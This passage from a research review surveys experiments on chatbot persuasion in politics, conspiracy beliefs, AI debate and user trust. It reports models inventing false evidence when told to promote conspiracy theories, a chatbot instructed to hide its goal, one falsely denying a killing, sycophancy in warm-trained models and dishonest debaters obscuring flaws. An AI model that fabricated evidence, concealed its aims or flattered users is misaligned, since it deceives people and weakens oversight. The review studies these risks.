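A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, failed because the campaign video appeared as a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the result for a similar advertisement from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment cut the advertisement's effect from 9.7 percentage points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, but this is weaker evidence than the tuition result because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

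The earlier study, one of the seven in the meta-analysis, found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human campaign material. It also used live conversation in nearly the same setting, which supports the view that the models themselves have become more persuasive since then.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models, this time without an advertisement. The chatbots argued against whatever view each participant held. The table shows how many percentage points each developer's model moved people on a position, so the columns are best for comparing developers.

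| Developer | Tuition, August | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 14.5 |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 18.8 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 | Not tested |

Claude came first every time. Grok came last twice, and the order in the middle varied. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.4 points, so a gap of one or two points between adjacent models could easily be due to chance, but Claude's six-point lead over Grok in November is too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

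The models were also much better at moving people towards the Democratic position than away from it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the effect was 26.2 percentage points towards it and 11.8 points away. The two figures come from different people, since only opponents of a policy heard the case for it. The models may argue the liberal side better, or conservatives who sign up for online studies may be easier to persuade on these two issues.

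Chen and colleagues' results fit badly with the idea that facts explain AI's success. They told half the chatbots to persuade with evidence, using the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, and told the other half only to persuade. Overall, the evidence instruction made no difference. In November it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had also been less persuasive with it in August. In a separate analysis of 4,790 conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was practically unrelated to how far people were persuaded.

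Urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, was associated with larger shifts. GPT-5 often did this when it wasn't told to use evidence. But a chatbot may suggest a phone call because the person already seems convinced, so the urging could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

The two research groups measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims of any kind, while Chen and colleagues had a model rate how prominent named sources and figures were. A chatbot can make many claims without citing anything. Still, a method that helps one company's models and hurts another's isn't a general way to make chatbots persuasive. The claim count may be a proxy for some other feature that persuasive conversations share.

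The AI also had more time to persuade people than the advertisement did. A typical chat in August had seven turns and 614 words from the AI, while the video lasted a minute at most. The result shows that a conversation with AI is more persuasive than a short video once someone agrees to have it, but it may not be a better use of a campaign's money, because a video can reach people who would never agree to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot.

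### Text, paid strangers and small donations

Typed conversation suits AI. In the contests with experts, people couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues had good reasons for these rules, such as stopping people from pasting in AI-written text. But outside the experiment, a professional who campaigns by text message could have a stock of answers ready.

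Speech would narrow the gap. In the 95 seconds a debater took to type 54 words, someone speaking at 130 words a minute could say about 200. The AI's typical message would take more than two minutes to read aloud, so it would lose most of its advantage in speed, much as the limited AI did. A spoken debate between a coached debater and an AI might therefore be close. The human would still need to know the facts from memory, and having a voice and a face may add little. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which good listening over video added nothing.

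Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports an experiment in which 4,300 Americans discussed politics with AI callers. Callers with male voices and callers with female voices changed opinions by about the same amount. The experiment compared synthetic voices with each other, so it doesn't show whether AI callers are more or less persuasive than human callers.

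Another reason for caution is that the listeners had signed up for paid studies, and many took part several times. Repeated practice doesn't explain the result, because the AI also led in people's first sessions. It led in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined. But payment kept people reading for a quarter of an hour, and outside a study most would close the window. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that raised its cause only when the topic came up naturally had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

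The human persuaders were also all strangers to their listeners. A friend who texts about an election, or a doctor who messages a patient about a vaccine, starts with trust that neither the debaters nor the chatbots had in these experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI may not be more persuasive than such people. They also didn't test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

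Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also objects that people were giving away only fractions of a pound, which may not carry over to real decisions about charity. The objection has some force, because AppcoUK's past donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36, and they gave their own money rather than a bonus they had received minutes earlier. But the canvassers faced the same low stakes, and if a pound is easy to give away, they should have found it easy to collect.

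Linch judges current AI to be somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, which is lower than the experiments suggest. Linch is considering a much wider set of skills than the experiments test, including building relationships, writing books and negotiating treaties, and gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in public life than to laboratory results. Even if Linch is right, AI could still be better than professionals at the narrower task of changing a willing stranger's mind in a text chat.

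## Persuading people of true and false claims

A dishonest persuader has to make up some evidence or leave things out. If listeners noticed this, an AI should be more persuasive when it argues for true claims than for false ones. The contests with debaters give some reason to doubt that listeners notice, since the number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate. But those contests were about policies, where neither side is simply right. Conspiracy theories allow a clearer test because most of the popular ones are false.

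### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds with facts had failed because they didn't answer each believer's own reasons. Many psychologists have instead thought that facts can't change these believers' minds because the belief meets a need, such as a feeling of control.

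Two experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with the model, which took about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model argued against the reasons the participant had given. The control group discussed a neutral subject.

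In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second it fell by 12.3 points more. This is the well-known reduction of about 20% in the average rating, such as a fall from 80 to 64. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

Costello and colleagues measured belief again among participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. Political opinions return towards their starting point much faster, possibly because people who learn why a piece of evidence is wrong have little reason to believe it again, whereas supporters and opponents of a policy keep arguing about it. The conversations worked less well on people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief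 fell by 5.8 points more than the control group's (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4).

### The correction and the replications

In 2026, *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis code hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that correcting the analysis didn't change the direction, significance or substantive size of the results.

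Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The main analyses use 2,044 of these people. The summary still gives a reduction of about 20%, but the detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may be slightly inaccurate.

Replications are better evidence than a reanalysis of the same data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate European team, also found that chatbots reduced such beliefs.

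Most of the other replications involve the original researchers. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues had AI fact-check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. The conversations reduced this belief more than a plain statement that it was wrong did. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, describes a study it supported that found a lasting fall in such beliefs.

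### Which part of the conversation works

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tests why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. The table shows the average fall in belief among about 1,016 of the participants in the first experiment, who talked to a GPT-4 model.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
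| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The rated statement left out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| The AI used no facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. It still told people that the theory was false, but relied mostly on stories and appeals to empathy. Because the comparison tests facts and reasoning together against storytelling, it can't separate the effect of the facts from that of the reasoning. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may have had small effects.

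Another group received replies about half as long, with 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. Their belief fell by 13.8 points, no less than in the original. This doesn't fit well with the idea that persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims. A few claims that answer the person's own reasons may persuade as well as a long list.

In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single message tailored to the person lowered it by 11.8, compared with a drop of 1.4 in the control group. Costello and colleagues conclude that people might debunk theories about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, though few people know enough about every theory a stranger might bring up.

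In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested the method while facts were still scarce, within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both cases, chats with Google's Gemini models lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. They also lowered it more than a list of 15 checked facts did, by 5.6 points for Trump and 6.5 for Kirk.

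Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting Gemini relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions. These tactics weren't randomly assigned, so it isn't clear that they produced the effect. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini falsely claimed that he hadn't been murdered.

The benefit may extend to later events, but the evidence is mixed. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to Gemini about the first attempt on his life were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second. The conversations in the Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan.

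### People who resisted

Average effects hide the people whom the AI didn't convince. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on an analysis of the 2024 transcripts, in which resistance was especially important among the people most invested in their theory. Some of them treated the chatbot as a gullible person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another said it took anything in writing as the truth.

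These objections are about the speaker, so more evidence from the same speaker might not answer them. A person who distrusts official reports has little reason to accept a chatbot's summary of them. But the transcripts can't show whether people resisted because they saw the chatbot as naive. They might have already decided to reject its arguments and then looked for a fault in it.

Wardle and colleagues want researchers to ask people what they think a chatbot is and how it works before the conversation starts. They also warn that a failed attempt could strengthen a resistant person's belief. Average belief fell in every subgroup that the 2024 study estimated, but some individuals' beliefs may still have strengthened.

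### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In all of these experiments the AI argued against the theory, so they can't show whether truth helped it persuade people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories. An early version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January 2026 with three experiments. The researchers later added a fourth, bringing the total to 3,996 American participants.

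Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on the usual scale. Software randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

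The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI argued for. The last column gives the share of supporting claims that the software rated false when the AI argued for the theory.

| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
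| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about equally persuasive arguing for the theory and against it. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The newer models moved people further. Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against the theory, while Claude and Grok were somewhat more persuasive when they argued for it. Averaged across these three models, the shift was about 20 points in both directions. Persuasion didn't increase with the share of claims that were false. That share was more than twice as high for Gemini as for Claude, but Gemini moved people less towards the theory.

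The study had no control group, so it can't show exactly how much of the movement in each direction came from the AI. This is a small concern, because earlier control groups barely moved. The gap between the two randomly assigned groups, about 26 points in the first experiment, doesn't depend on how a control group would have moved.

One result suggested an advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Some of this difference may be because the average starting belief was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise.

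People who talked to the AI that promoted the theory also rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer in the first two experiments. (A pooled analysis of all four experiments reports better overall ratings for the AI that argued against the theory, and the paper doesn't explain the conflict.)

Truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can embarrass them. However, participants wrote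 the posts only as an exercise and did not publish them.

### Undoing the harm

Everyone who had talked to an AI promoting a theory then learned that it had probably misled them, and had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One person's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

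This shows that people don't cling to a belief just because an AI has recently argued for it. But this was a best case, with help that someone misled by a chatbot at home would not get. The correction came straight away, the correcting model had the full transcript, and participants had just read that the first AI might have lied.

### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be persuasive but always use accurate and truthful arguments. This instruction reduced its effect from 11.9 points to 4.6 when it promoted a theory, but made little difference when it argued against one.

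The instruction worked in two ways. First, GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Second, in the remaining conversations, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's. The researchers attribute most of the instruction's effect to the first mechanism, but their figures suggest that the weaker arguments mattered at least as much.

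Some of the effect remained because true statements can mislead. An AI can mention that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, which is true of several governments, and leave the reader to infer that it is doing so now. A fact-checker who goes through the conversation claim by claim would find nothing to correct. A person who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would also leave the instruction out of the prompt.

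A developer can build a similar limit into the model itself. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 was allowed to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, so this protection was not standard among leading models.

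### Looking up political facts

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to persuade them. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this more ordinary use in Britain. They surveyed 2,499 adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their choice. The estimate depends on the question, since only 9% named chatbots when asked about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks.

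In the first of a series of randomised trials, 1,147 people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and rated the statements again. Research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. The improvement was practically the same with both methods, and chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner.

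Researching these topics also moved people towards more progressive views. Since this happened equally with search engines, it isn't good evidence that the chatbots were politically biased.

A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither version made people less well informed. However, the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, so it could have moved half the people towards the facts and the other half away from them without changing the average. This may explain the apparent conflict with the conspiracy experiments. It also means the trial shows little about what would happen if a chatbot consistently pushed one false view.

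The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. This conclusion is reasonable for people who use ordinary chatbots to look up well-documented issues. The trials covered four topics and used models without web search, so they are weaker evidence about breaking news, where Gemini got a basic fact about Kirk wrong.

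### Two models arguing before a judge

The corrective conversations worked because a second speaker exposed the first one's errors. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this idea to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models argue for different answers to a question, and a less informed judge decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A false answer usually depends on a false step, and the opponent only has to show the judge that step, so the judge doesn't have to check the whole argument.

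In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories, each with one right answer and one wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater argued for its assigned answer, and software marked which of its quotations appeared in the text.

| Judge | Without a debate | After a debate |
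|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% correct | 76% correct |
| People | 60% correct | 88% correct |

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, partly by generating several drafts and choosing the one a judge would find most convincing. This made the judges more accurate. One might have expected the opposite from the political experiments, where pushing models to persuade made their claims less accurate.

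In a debate, by contrast, the judge hears both sides. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's chance of picking the right answer depends on the gap between the two arguments' scores. If the argument for the right answer scores 1.0 and the one for the wrong answer scores 0.5, the judge picks the right answer 62% of the time. If practice adds 1.0 to the first score but only 0.5 to the second, because there is more real evidence to find for the right answer, the gap doubles and the judge is right 73% of the time. If instead only the argument for the wrong answer improves, from 0.5 to 1.5, the judge is right 38% of the time.

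People with a single adviser have nobody else to point out what is wrong with a bad argument. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, persuaders argued for right and wrong answers about equally often. Claude changed more answers than human persuaders did, but it didn't make people better informed. They averaged about 69% correct with Claude and 70% with a human partner or alone.

Other experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from short exchanges of human-written arguments. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat a single adviser across a range of tasks. But debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Results varied on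 other tasks, such as mathematics.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the conspiracy experiments. People, some with strong prior beliefs, judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after hearing from only one. The gain was smaller for sceptics, who most needed the help, than for people who already held mainstream views.

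A debate can also mislead a judge who can't follow it. A dishonest debater may split its case into so many small steps that even an honest opponent can't find the false one in time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which a debater gains nothing from this tactic, but the argument is mathematical and rests on assumptions about the debaters. Judges can also fall for confident wording, as the model judges described by Noels and colleagues did. Khan's judges had some protection because software checked the quotations. Without such a check, a debater could invent evidence as freely as Gemini and Grok did for the conspiracy theories, and the judge would have only the opponent's word that it was false.

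## What makes people trust or distrust a machine speaker

The judge of a debate between two AI systems can compare the two systems' claims, but someone using a single chatbot has to decide alone how far to believe it, and often goes by what it seems to be and how it talks. These cues help only if they lead people to trust the system as much as its reliability warrants. Most experiments measure whether a cue raises or lowers trust, and few check whether the system deserved that trust.

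### Social partner or neutral instrument

Communication researchers have two ideas about how people see a talking machine. The first is that people respond socially to computers, so when a machine uses everyday language and takes turns, they judge it much as they would a person, by whether it seems able, honest and well-meaning. The second, known as the machine heuristic, is that people assume machines are objective because machines follow rules and have no feelings or interests of their own. If so, people should find a speaker more credible simply because it is a machine.

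Researchers in Germany tested the machine heuristic in February 2024. They showed 1,059 people the same correct information about nanoparticles in sunscreen and attributed it to either a chatbot or a scientist, "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt". People considered the scientist more objective, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On seven-point scales, they also rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 against 4.96).

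People rated the scientist as more objective, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the scientist's lead in trust. However, ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely correlated (about 0.85) that both may reflect a single general impression.

The wording was the same, so nothing in the text justified trusting the chatbot less. But few readers can check facts about nanoparticles, so preferring a professor to a 2024 chatbot was a sensible guess. Participants also read a conversation instead of having one.

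In an earlier experiment with 508 people, the same team added a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on trustworthiness or credibility. More than half the participants failed a check on whether they remembered it, but excluding them didn't change the result. People's existing attitude to chatbots predicted their trust in this one much better than the warning did.

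### What an AI label changes

Labelling a text as AI-generated can lower people's opinion of it without making it less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), researchers labelled an article as AI-generated for half of a representative sample of UK adults. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. Labels on the policy messages described earlier didn't significantly change how far opinions moved.

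Experts' opinion of advice can also differ from how they use it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, but the label didn't change how often they followed the advice or how accurate they were.

The effect of an AI label also depends on what readers believe about the other texts they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb host profiles. Labeling a profile as AI-written lowered trust in the host only when readers believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, presumably because readers who think every host used AI have no reason to trust one less for it.

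When only some items in a set carry a warning about disputed content, people tend to believe the unlabelled ones more, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. A label identifying a text's author doesn't show whether the text is true, so it can improve calibration only if AI texts are less accurate than the human texts around them.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much this knowledge protects people from persuasion. In the study, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the information around it varied.

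| What participants saw | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

Labelling the chatbot as an AI made no meaningful difference to how persuasive it was, how warmly people felt towards it or how manipulative they found it. Participants didn't need the label, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, and 29.5% of those who saw no label thought they remembered one.

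A label stating the chatbot's purpose halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw this label argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale. They also wrote slightly more messages than people without a label, so leaving early doesn't explain the drop in influence.

It isn't clear which part of the information made the difference. The card described what the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it had been instructed to hide its goal. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds were persuaded almost as much as those who didn't. Learning that a chatbot is trying to hide its goal may therefore make people more wary than learning the goal itself.

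Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't measure whether the information helped people tell good arguments from bad ones. The estimated effect was smaller on all 60 policies, which looks more like general caution than better judgement of particular claims. Such caution is useful against a campaign that hides its purpose, but it would be harmful if a health service had to show the same card before giving accurate advice about vaccines.

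### Perceived political bias

A warning about political bias also targets the speaker rather than the argument. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning about ChatGPT, described earlier, cut persuasion by 28%. Their experiment, with 2,144 Americans, also tested two milder warnings. One mentioned the slant in the training data but left out OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, and it cut persuasion by 23%. The other said that AI systems can be biased, without saying in which direction, and had practically no effect.

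People didn't much mind that a chatbot might be biased unless someone told them it was biased against them. This may be why general disclaimers under a chat window have so little effect.

The researchers made the same chatbot look hostile to each party, using what they say was only factual information. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The warning worked about equally well on both groups. A politician or a rival company could do the same with a few selected facts before people have a real conversation with a chatbot.

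These warnings lowered trust without making it better calibrated. ChatGPT had been told to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to make up evidence. Measured against that consensus, people who saw the warning ended up less accurate than those who didn't. If ChatGPT had argued for the misconceptions, the same warning would presumably have protected people from them.

The warning lowered ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been by 0.31 SD, but lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 SD. Measuring general trust alone would therefore have missed most of the warning's effect.

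### Warmth

People seem to trust a chatbot more when it comes across as competent or warm. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that both qualities predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Warmth, but not competence, also predicted how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

A friendly manner is not a useful sign that a chatbot is reliable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that friendly chatbots can be less reliable. The researchers rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and trained five models on the results. They then tested the models with questions about medicine, general knowledge, common myths and conspiracy theories.

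On average, the models trained to give warm replies gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad. A warm model is therefore more likely to agree with a user who says they feel low and think the Earth is flat. Models trained in the same way on cold, direct replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors.

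The warm models mostly did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests could release a friendlier model without noticing that it was less accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models rather than listeners. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people follow a warm chatbot more readily than a neutral one. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers with emojis, "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots.

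People who used the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = .030). The estimated increase was nearly as large for right answers (1.9 times the odds, p = .057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely on incorrect advice, but it seems more likely that warmth made people agree with whatever the chatbot said. Even that is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (p = .077).

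Warmth made an assistant less persuasive in *Personalized to Persuade*, where it argued against experts who wanted to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. A version that added praise and emojis reduced people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain version did. One possible reason is that emojis look out of place in advice on a flood budget, as jokes did in advice on food supplements. Warmth didn't significantly change trust in the assistant. Participants had already rated the plain version above the middle of the scale for warmth, so extra friendliness may have added little.

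### Personality and voice

Developers can give a chatbot more specific traits than warmth. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) built eight chatbots that asked for donations to charity. Each was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each of the 360 participants talked to one chatbot.

People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, and came away in a worse mood and less attached to the cause. Yet the lower trust didn't produce lower donations. People who talked to these chatbots showed a tendency to give more, though only a tendency, and the chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on what people decided.

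This is puzzling because people who trusted their chatbot more also gave more. Both findings can be true if generous people tend to think well of a chatbot that asks for money, in which case their trust wouldn't cause their donations. Genç and colleagues suggest that gloomy language makes people feel bad and that they give to feel better. If so, a chatbot could raise more money in a way that makes people like it less.

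Matching a chatbot's personality to the user's has had little effect on decisions. Rahman and colleagues adapted a chatbot's style to each participant's personality, such as by using exclamation marks and emojis for extraverts. People noticed that the style suited them, but it didn't reliably change their choices or their opinion of the chatbot. The researchers cite an earlier study in which matching made people like a system more but didn't make it more persuasive. In that study, a dominant style was more persuasive, though people liked it less.

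There is little good evidence on how a machine's voice affects trust. Rahman and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred a synthetic voice that matched their own personality and had a higher opinion of what it said. Both this research and the experiment with AI phone calls compare one artificial voice with another, so neither can show whether people trust a chatbot more when it speaks than when it writes.

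### References to the user's circumstances

People can also find a chatbot trustworthy because its advice seems to fit their lives. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 240 people who ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and then ranked them again. In half the conversations, the model tied its arguments to personal facts such as job, income, age or household. It might tell a cautious person close to retirement, for example, that a company's steady profits suited someone at that stage of life.

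These references raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and people's new rankings moved closer to the one the AI recommended. But the references made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the AI, including its competence, honesty and likeability. People did notice that the advice was personal, and said it had influenced them more.

The ranking the AI recommended did not depend on the participant. The software rotated through the six possible rankings of the three companies, assigning one to the AI before receiving any information about the person's preferences. The AI then made that ranking sound suited to the person's life. Following the recommendation more often could not have been a sign of better judgement, because another person with the same job and savings could have received the reverse order with equally personal reasons.

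People whose rankings started furthest from the AI's moved towards it most, even though they considered its advice less correct than other people did. This is partly because someone who already agrees with the AI has no room to move closer. Still, the result shows that people can act on advice they doubt.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, the assistant explained the flood project with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies. Used alone, these analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive, as did warmth alone. Combining the two removed most of the loss, but the assistant was still no more persuasive than the plain version.

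The two experiments used personal information differently. A person's income is somewhat relevant to how much investment risk to take, but a comparison with gardening doesn't help anyone judge whether a flood budget is too large. The analogies also made the answers about 21 words longer, which may have diluted the arguments. Neither experiment can show whether personal references improve calibration, because neither task had a correct answer.

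### Taking sides

A chatbot that disagrees with people may change their minds more but lose their trust. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. One version always opposed the participant's view, one always supported it and one gave both sides. Participants then discussed the same issue with another person.

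People trusted the opposing chatbot less but were more likely to change their opinion after talking to it. Those who had talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner afterwards.

Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the size of these differences is very uncertain. Their direction makes sense, because only the opposing chatbot spent the whole conversation giving people reasons to change their minds. If a company chose between the versions by asking users which one they trusted, it would drop the one that challenged them most.

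### Sycophancy

A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters users on any subject, regardless of merit, so they can't learn from its agreement whether they are right. Similarly, if a friend praises every poem you write, their praise doesn't help you judge the latest one.

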